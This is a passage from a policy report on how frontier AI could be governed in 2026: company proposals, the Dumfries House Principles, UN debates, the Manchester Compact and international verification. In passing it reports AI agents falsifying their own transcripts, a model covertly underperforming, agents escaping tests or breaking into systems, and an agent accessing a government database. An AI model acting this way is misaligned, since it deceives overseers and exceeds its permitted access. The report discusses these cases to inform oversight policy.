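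Microsoft proposes controls on agents that do not depend on the model's good behaviour. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Systems outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others could verify. The most consequential systems would also have an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or end unauthorised activity. Records kept outside the model would have made it easier to investigate OpenAI's agents, some of which had falsified their own transcripts.

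Microsoft has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose these proposals. The heaviest testing would fall mainly on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are more advanced than its own. But Microsoft also sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so a delayed release could cost it money. It also sells software for managing identities and permissions, so a rule requiring an identity for every agent would bring it new customers. These interests are a reason to examine the details carefully, but they do not weaken the argument for government testing.

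The paper proposes that governments build on standards and practices companies already use and involve industry experts from the start, while keeping authority over requirements and important decisions. This would save time, since companies have most of the expertise. But it would also let companies shape the first drafts, which regulators with few specialists might find hard to challenge.

### The Dumfries House Principles

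On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten principles for AI. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, as well as from government, universities and civil society, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

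Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings. Four of them bear most directly on frontier developers:

- "Prudence at the frontier is common sense"
- Power over AI brings responsibility, and whoever holds it should have to answer for it
- People must stay accountable for the decisions with the highest stakes
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design

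The other six describe AI as a driver of human progress, apply the principles to both the physical and digital worlds, and call for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, wider access to education, and AI that serves people and the environment.

None of the ten headings sets levels of responsibility or includes outside checks. The heading on power comes closest to graduated responsibility because it implies that more powerful companies have more to answer for, but it doesn't specify which duties come with how much power, or to whom a company should answer. The heading on human accountability is based on the stakes of a decision, so it is closer to European rules on high-risk uses than to a scale of model capability.

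Each principle also has practical implications. Under the human accountability principle, anyone affected by a major decision about health, justice, education or security in which AI played a part should have a person to appeal to. A hospital or court could act on that more easily than a developer. The text also calls for special protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that, under the principles, developers should address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

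The principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, and no organisation checks whether companies follow them. Ditchley states that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Hassabis praised this, saying that the initiative "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values and people's relationship with technology (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

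It is also unclear how firmly the companies have committed themselves. Thesis9 says they put their names to the text, but KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays an AI Weekly account that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". If that account is right, a company accused of ignoring the principles could reply that it never agreed to them.

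Campaigners and politicians could still quote the principles against a company that had publicly welcomed them, though they would have more success with the specific parts. A company that removed every route to a human appeal would plainly have departed from the text, but almost any developer could claim to be prudent. The Joint Commitment is more useful here because there is little room to dispute whether a company hired an outside auditor.

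Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in Ditchley's announcement that engineers still need to make clear who is accountable for an AI system from its design to its retirement, keep checking it as it evolves, and be ready to step in if it fails. Each of these could become a duty that an outsider could check.

### What the companies have done

Some companies have a fuller record on outside access and publication than others, and companies' records do not always match what their leaders have asked for.

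| Company | What it or its leaders have backed | Access for outsiders | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | METR staff attacked its monitoring in March and received employee-like access in October | Marks up changes to its framework; redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast its research was accelerating |
| OpenAI | The FRONTIER Act | Let METR investigate the July break-in but excluded several questions; signed agreements with four assessors in November | Published GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance; California alleges that it disclosed 27 of more than 80 losses of control |
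| Google | A standards body | Joined METR's pilot study; Google DeepMind signed a federal testing agreement | Published a safety framework |
| Microsoft | Compulsory government testing at the frontier | Signed a federal testing agreement | Published a safety framework |
| Meta | The Joint Commitment | Joined METR's pilot study | Published a safety framework; disclosed that a research model had escaped a test |
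| xAI | Testing by rivals | Signed a federal testing agreement | Published a safety framework but no account of its four revisions |

Anthropic follows its own proposals most closely on access, where it has given METR the kind that Amodei recommends. Its record on publication is more mixed. OpenAI has also opened up considerably, though according to Mowshowitz not as far as Sam Altman had promised.

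Readers cannot use the table to rank the companies by safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest lists of embarrassing findings partly because they gave outsiders access and published some of what their own staff found. A company that gave outsiders no access could have equally bad problems and a cleaner public record. This is an argument for making access compulsory, because under a voluntary system the companies that cooperate get most of the bad publicity.

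George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said at the launch of the Dumfries House Principles that developers have a responsibility "to ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026, but outsiders could not easily check by how much, and either company could speed up again without asking anyone.

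### The case for lighter rules

Some critics think governments should leave the companies' voluntary system alone for now. Londono, of the Cato Institute, called the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step", but acknowledged that it left questions open.

The best argument for this view is that the science is too young to write into law. A statute that named particular tests would require companies to keep passing them even after researchers had found better ones. A law passed in 2025 might well have required outside testing of finished models shortly before release, which the Hugging Face break-in later showed was too late. Embedded assessment, which addresses that problem, began in 2026 with a voluntary agreement between METR and Anthropic. Companies and evaluators could try it, find its faults and change the terms within months.

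Advocates of lighter rules can also warn against giving officials too much discretion. The June export controls showed that a government can force a company to withdraw its models without publishing the standard it applied. A permanent power to block releases could lead to favouritism, or let an administration punish a company that had criticised it. A regulator may also become too cautious, because people blame it far more for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a useful one.

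In October 2026 AISI, Britain's testing body, announced that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" but wanted to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI has no power to mandate anything, so this position may reflect its legal limits as much as its judgement. But it has more experience of testing these models than almost any other government body, and its approach gives testing methods time to improve before anyone writes them into a standard.

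These arguments are much stronger against laws that prescribe test methods than against laws that give outsiders access. Legislators could require developers to admit evaluators, report serious incidents and answer questions truthfully, while leaving the choice of tests to people who can change them quickly. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit official discretion. The flexibility of voluntary rules has also let developers weaken their commitments, as Zhu's count shows.

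### Who would write the rules

Other critics worry that the largest companies would use safety rules against their competitors. Khan's complaint that audits could become a "tollbooth" for start-ups also applies to a standards body. A flat fee would burden the smallest developers most, though fees proportional to spending would solve that part of the problem.

Influence over the tests is harder to deal with. Staff from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic know more than most people about where frontier models fail, so a new body would want their help. Even without bad intent, they might design tests around the safeguards their companies already had. A newcomer with a different but equally safe design could then fail. The established companies would also know the kinds of questions in advance and could train their models to do well on them.

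A body that could slow the whole industry would also raise an antitrust problem, because the law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. An agreement among three leading developers to delay their releases might make the public safer, but it could also protect their prices. Government oversight would help, because companies would find it harder to disguise a commercial agreement as a safety measure if a public agency had to approve any slowdown and publish its reasons.

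Hassabis's plan includes government oversight, which makes it better than pure self-regulation. Critics of incumbents would probably want more, such as a board with a majority of outsiders, tests whose contents are hidden from member companies, and a right for small developers to challenge rules before they take effect.

### Why pledges may not be enough

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, supports outside testing but doubts that it can work alone. She told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, a way to report failed checks outside the company, an obligation to fix what evaluators find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, evaluations could become "a checkbox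 exercise". She cited finance and aviation as fields where the limits of third-party assessments have become clear.

The Joint Commitment does badly by these criteria because a company need not share its auditor's findings with anyone outside. Microsoft's proposal does better because governments would set the standards and keep authority over important decisions. The organization Hassabis proposes could also meet the criteria if it had legal powers over every developer. Rubio-Licht adds that companies should have to fix or withhold any model that fails, but doubts that the Trump administration sees enough danger to require this.

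In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee heard evidence about AI that made sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and flagged workers for discipline without good reason. None of these harms requires a frontier model, and the companies' proposals for testing advanced models before release would do little to prevent them.

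Contracts that shift liability would also weaken graduated responsibility at the frontier. Suppose a law made Alder strictly liable for harm caused by its third model, but Alder's contract required a hospital using the model to reimburse it for any claim. Alder would pay injured patients and then recover the money from the hospital. Its legal liability would rise with the model's capability, but its financial incentive to make the model safer would stay much the same. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists liability and redress among the ten gaps in Britain's framework. To close that gap, a law would have to limit how much liability a developer could pass to customers, especially those who could not inspect the model or change how it worked.

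## International proposals and the responses of other states

On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia, like most countries, has little control over how OpenAI tests its agents in the United States. New York University's Center on International Cooperation reports in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's UN General Assembly debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. The center describes governments working at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new institutions.

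### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, is a joint statement that 22 leaders and ministers issued on 21 September. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
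2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

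The Call directs its request for outside evaluation to companies and does not ask governments to require such tests by law, which limits the request's force. A company can make a test compulsory for its own staff, but it cannot bind its competitors, and it can drop the rule later.

The Call includes graduated responsibility only in its request to UN members, where it applies to governments. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the model's developer would not automatically take on further obligations. The Call also does not define the thresholds or specify who would report that a model had crossed one.

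The list of signatories begins with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and includes the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, but the Finnish list of 21 September names 20, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland.

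None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) had signed the Call when it was published, and neither had Japan or India, though it remained open for other leaders to endorse. France was, however, about to chair a Council meeting on the subject, and Britain was offering to broker a wider agreement, which may be easier for a country that has not already joined one side.

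### The Security Council meeting

The Council met on 23 September for its first session specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the most demanding proposals. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio said the companies can slow down, rejecting their argument that they would do so if competition didn't force them to hurry.

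Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This would amount to a licence requirement if someone other than the company judged the evidence, but Altman's international proposals were more modest. He asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another about new threats. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

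Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Third, he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter for global security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes these proposals most fully.

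Amodei's example shows why agreeing on a ban and verifying it are separate problems. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. A ban on using AI to help develop such weapons would be at least as hard to verify, since a government could run a model on its own computers.

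Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents do. Outsiders could then study a break-in like the one at his company without first negotiating for access. The records can contain customers' private data and details of a company's research, so a workable rule would probably need to restrict who could read some of them. Delangue also called for wider use of open-source AI, which would benefit Hugging Face because it hosts open-source models.

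### Washington and Beijing

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). In the official American statement, which the Center on International Cooperation quotes, he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

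The administration had held this position all year. In February, Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and that adoption would suffer under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In June, the State Department proposed an alternative called "innovation sovereignty", in which free-market economies would cooperate and treat AI mainly as an opportunity (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). At the start of September, the United States prepared to ask the other members of the G20, a forum of large economies, not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, points out that the United States was objecting to any body that could write rules, whatever those rules might be.

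Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The Joint Commitment that Trump signed a few days later gave foreign governments no role.

The American objection applies most strongly to a body that could halt development, which would give rival states some control over American companies and might delay useful products for reasons that have little to do with safety. It applies much less to sharing incident reports or agreeing on how to measure a capability, because neither gives anyone power over a developer. The United States has accepted the need for some cooperation in its deal with China on incidents.

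China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position at the Council. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and developing countries to have more influence. He asked states to align their rules and technical standards so that a global framework with broad support could form soon, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In another Council debate in November, he again called for unity and cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

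Fu also criticised forming exclusive "small circles" in technology and forcing countries to choose sides, which he said would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. That criticism fits American partnerships that leave China out. Fu promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join.

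China's plan would give governments more say over AI without necessarily giving outside scientists more access to developers. In Xinhua's account, Fu encouraged open-source development, which lets anyone test a Chinese model after its release, but he did not offer to let foreign evaluators examine unreleased models. A government that wanted to check a Chinese model before its weights became public would still need the cooperation of the developer or the Chinese government.

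### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already pitched the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, after receiving a warning letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), he gave the plan a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a "Manchester Compact":

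- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

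The guardrail on independent experts would put outside checks into an agreement among the world's largest economies. It leaves open almost everything that would make those checks independent, including who selects the experts, who pays them and whether the company can edit their findings. Burnham went a little further when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The official announcement does not include this suggestion. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript of the exchange.

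None of the four guardrails varies duties by capability, so a small developer would have the same obligations as OpenAI unless the standards beneath the compact distinguished between them. AISI is due to publish details of those standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and it could include capability thresholds in them.

The guardrail on bad actors may cause disagreement with China and supporters of open models. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". That is hard to reconcile with publishing weights for anyone to download, which Fu and Delangue both encouraged. Negotiators could avoid the conflict by restricting only models above a threshold for dangerous capabilities, but they would then have to agree on the threshold.

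Burnham presented the guardrails as the start of a conversation and said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. Britain aims to reach agreement during its presidency, which leads up to a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the timetable could change dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

#### How other governments may respond

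The United States had stated its objection before the compact was named. At the September Council meeting, Kratsios argued against new global structures, while the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to use the G20 to seek a single set of global standards. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and warnings from technology companies among the main obstacles.

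The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the text. Only five of its 19 member countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) were on the September list of signatories to the Call for Control. The United States would be more likely to accept a compact limited to test methods and incident reports than one that created an inspectorate. Fu's speech suggests that China would welcome common standards, but China might object if a group of large economies wrote them without most developing countries.

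The European Union has reasons to support the compact and to be careful with it. Von der Leyen had already signed a call for independent evaluation and shared incident reports. But the EU has binding rules on both subjects, and Stan notes that governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home. If the Manchester text were weaker than European law, companies could use it to argue that the law is too strict. According to Stan, Canada had signalled before the September G20 meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

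Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that the principles were "really good to hear". He then asked whether companies would accept them, given how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from METR's report on its research. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading companies and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

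Britain is asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. It intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could produce more consistent rules, but it gives other governments less reason to believe that Britain would accept the burden of these checks itself.

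According to Enikos, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to bring countries together on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. In 2009 the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards and reviews how members apply them but cannot compel members to follow them. The board worked partly because most members already had financial regulators with legal powers. Few countries have an equivalent regulator for frontier AI, so a similar board would have much less to coordinate.

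### What the UN's scientific panel can do

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Its main job is to assess existing research and summarise its policy implications without telling governments what to do. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting on safe AI development, gaps between rich and poor countries, and how national rules fit together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

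The panel can also publish shorter briefs, and it issued one on the Hugging Face break-in as the General Assembly opened in September 2026. A government with no AI specialists could learn from the brief what had happened and why scientists were worried, without relying on OpenAI or a rival company.

But the panel cannot demand a company's records, enter its offices or require it to run a test, so it can review only what others choose to publish. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its losses of control, a panel relying on those disclosures could analyse every one correctly and still miss most of the incidents. An inspector with access to the company's logs could look for the undisclosed ones.

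The UN panel is still useful to inspectors because its members can assess whether a test measures what its designers think it measures, compare conflicting studies and identify questions that nobody has investigated. Unlike the European Union's expert panel, it has no regulator to alert.

### Most frontier developers are in two countries

The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, and neither signed the Call when it was published. The signatories could legally impose its first request on the three major developers only if those companies operated or sold models in their territory. If a group of small countries made independent evaluation a condition of sale, a developer might choose not to sell there. The European market is harder to give up, so EU rules have more influence abroad than those of most other signatories.

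Some signatories also have their own developers. Cohere is Canadian, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in the United Arab Emirates. Canada and the Emirates could require independent evaluation of these developers now. This would test the arrangements in practice and answer the charge that the signatories only want rules for others, though it would not protect anyone from a failure at OpenAI or DeepSeek.

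Countries can also exert influence through supply chains. The Netherlands signed the Call, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Countries that control scarce equipment could make its sale conditional on outside checks, much as Belfield proposes for the chips themselves. The Call does not mention such conditions, which would invite retaliation and do little about the chips that developers already own.

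### Fear of exposing secrets or losing ground

An inspector who can tell whether a model is dangerous will often learn something about how the company built it. Anthropic cited the risk of helping competitors when it redacted METR's evidence. Governments also have reason for secrecy because a model that finds unknown software flaws can be a weapon, and details of its capabilities may reveal which targets are vulnerable. Neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors on trust alone.

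Each country may also fear that it will slow down while its rival secretly carries on. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it, and that the chance of detection is p. Cheating is a bad bet only if

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L).

If the penalty for cheating is four times the gain, a detection rate just above 20% is enough to deter cheating. If a government believes that a lead in AI is worth nine times the penalty, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of violations. Verification that is adequate for a modest agreement, such as one requiring prompt incident reports, could therefore fail for an agreement to limit the most advanced training.

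The best argument for Amodei's narrow agreements and for the US–China deal on incidents is that a notice that an agent has escaped reveals little about how its developer trained it, and a government gains little from hiding an escape that the other side will probably discover anyway. Governments can also start exchanging these notices before they trust each other. However, the country sending the notice decides what counts as an incident unless both sides agree on a definition, so Bengio's request for a common definition matters.

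### Countries without evaluators

Kenya signed the Call, but there is no public record of it running the models in the 2025 joint test of AI agents. A country in this position has to rely on others' findings. It may receive a reassuring report without being able to judge whether the testers asked the right questions or tried the model in the languages its people speak.

Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The offer could help quickly, because the institute has experienced testers and Britain's latest budget put £500 million towards a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defence. But AISI tests unreleased models only because their developers agree. A ministry in Nairobi that relied on AISI would depend on decisions made in London and San Francisco and would have no right to information from either.

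The Call addresses this problem by asking for access to trusted evaluation in every region, but it does not propose a source of funding. Shared regional institutes would be cheaper than one per country. They could begin with open-weight models, which they could test without permission, and specialise in local languages and risks that larger institutes neglect. Such an institute could draw on Kenyan researchers who already have experience writing test tasks.

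### Recognising other countries' tests

Governments have handled similar problems in other industries, with different amounts of disclosure.

| Arrangement | Example | What the developer's home country would have to reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | The US–China deal on AI incidents | That something went wrong, and perhaps how | The sender may define incidents narrowly |
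| Accepting foreign test data | Chemical safety tests in countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies | Results and methods | A mistake spreads to every country that accepts the data |
| Auditing national regulators | The UN's aviation agency, ICAO | How officials supervise companies | The auditors may never examine a model |
| Inspecting sites | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Facilities, records and materials | A government can refuse entry or expel inspectors |

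Mutual recognition means one country accepts tests done in another instead of repeating them. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have also joined. Each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

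That division would suit frontier AI, because governments are more likely to agree on a measurement than on an acceptable level of risk. If AISI found that the filters of Alder, the imaginary company from earlier sections, missed one dangerous request in 50, Canada could accept that figure and still require that they miss no more than one in 500. Alder would not have to repeat the same test in 20 countries, and evaluators, who are scarce, could work on something new.

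Unlike a chemical, an AI model can change every week after it is tested. Countries' recognition of one another's test results would therefore have to apply to a particular version with particular tools and safeguards, and lapse after any substantial change. Countries would also need to assess one another's testing institutes. Otherwise a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute and use the result everywhere, as banks once sought out the agencies that would give their securities the best credit ratings.

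Even good institutes would provide less protection if they accepted each other's results instead of repeating the tests. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7%. If one tests it and the other two accept the result, the chance stays at 30%. Repetition helps less when institutes use the same methods and share blind spots. A sensible scheme would share the results of routine tests but have several institutes test the most capable models independently.

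The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, offers a precedent for such a limit. More than 30 countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India, recognise one another's certificates, but generally only for the less demanding levels of evaluation. Governments keep the most sensitive work for their own specialists. Countries could likewise recognise one another's AAL-1 audits, the least demanding in Brundage and colleagues' scheme, long before they trusted foreign audits of models with military uses. China does not belong to the Common Criteria arrangement and might stay out of an AI version too.

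### An international verification body

The institution in the Call's third request would pass results between governments, set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach capability thresholds. The usual comparison is with the IAEA, whose inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and report violations. Belfield was already discussing an "IAEA for AI" in 2024.

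Nuclear inspectors can look for material that a country cannot easily copy or hide. An AI inspector would have to track computing power as well as models, because a thief or a government could copy a model's weights onto a disk. AAL-4, the highest level of assurance, was designed for this kind of problem, but Brundage and colleagues did not expect it to be practical before late 2027. An inspectorate founded before then would have to rely heavily on what governments declared.

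Enforcement would be difficult even with perfect evidence. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, could each veto measures against themselves. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The inspections still gave other countries information and warning, which may be the most an AI body could offer at first.

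A less intrusive body could audit regulators and leave the companies to them. The International Civil Aviation Organization examines whether governments supervise aviation safety properly, and other countries can restrict flights by airlines whose home regulator falls short. An AI equivalent would check whether a national regulator had qualified staff, independent evaluators, access to unreleased models and the power to act on what it found. Companies' trade secrets would stay with national examiners. Countries could then give easier market access to models from well-supervised developers. The United States and China would have to build stronger domestic systems to pass such an audit, and the United States currently objects to both the body and much of the regulation it would audit.

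Convening states when a model crosses a threshold might be easier to start, because a meeting requires no inspectorate. But governments would have to be notified in time. Suppose tests showed that Alder's third model could run experiments on its successor. If Alder took a week to tell its regulator, the regulator took two weeks to confirm the result, and governments needed another week to assemble, the model could have been working inside the company for a month before anyone outside the country discussed it. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on the thresholds, a notification deadline of a few days, and what Alder must not do until they have met. The United States would have to drop some of its objections to accept those restrictions on Alder, and China would have to accept the same notice period for its own developers.
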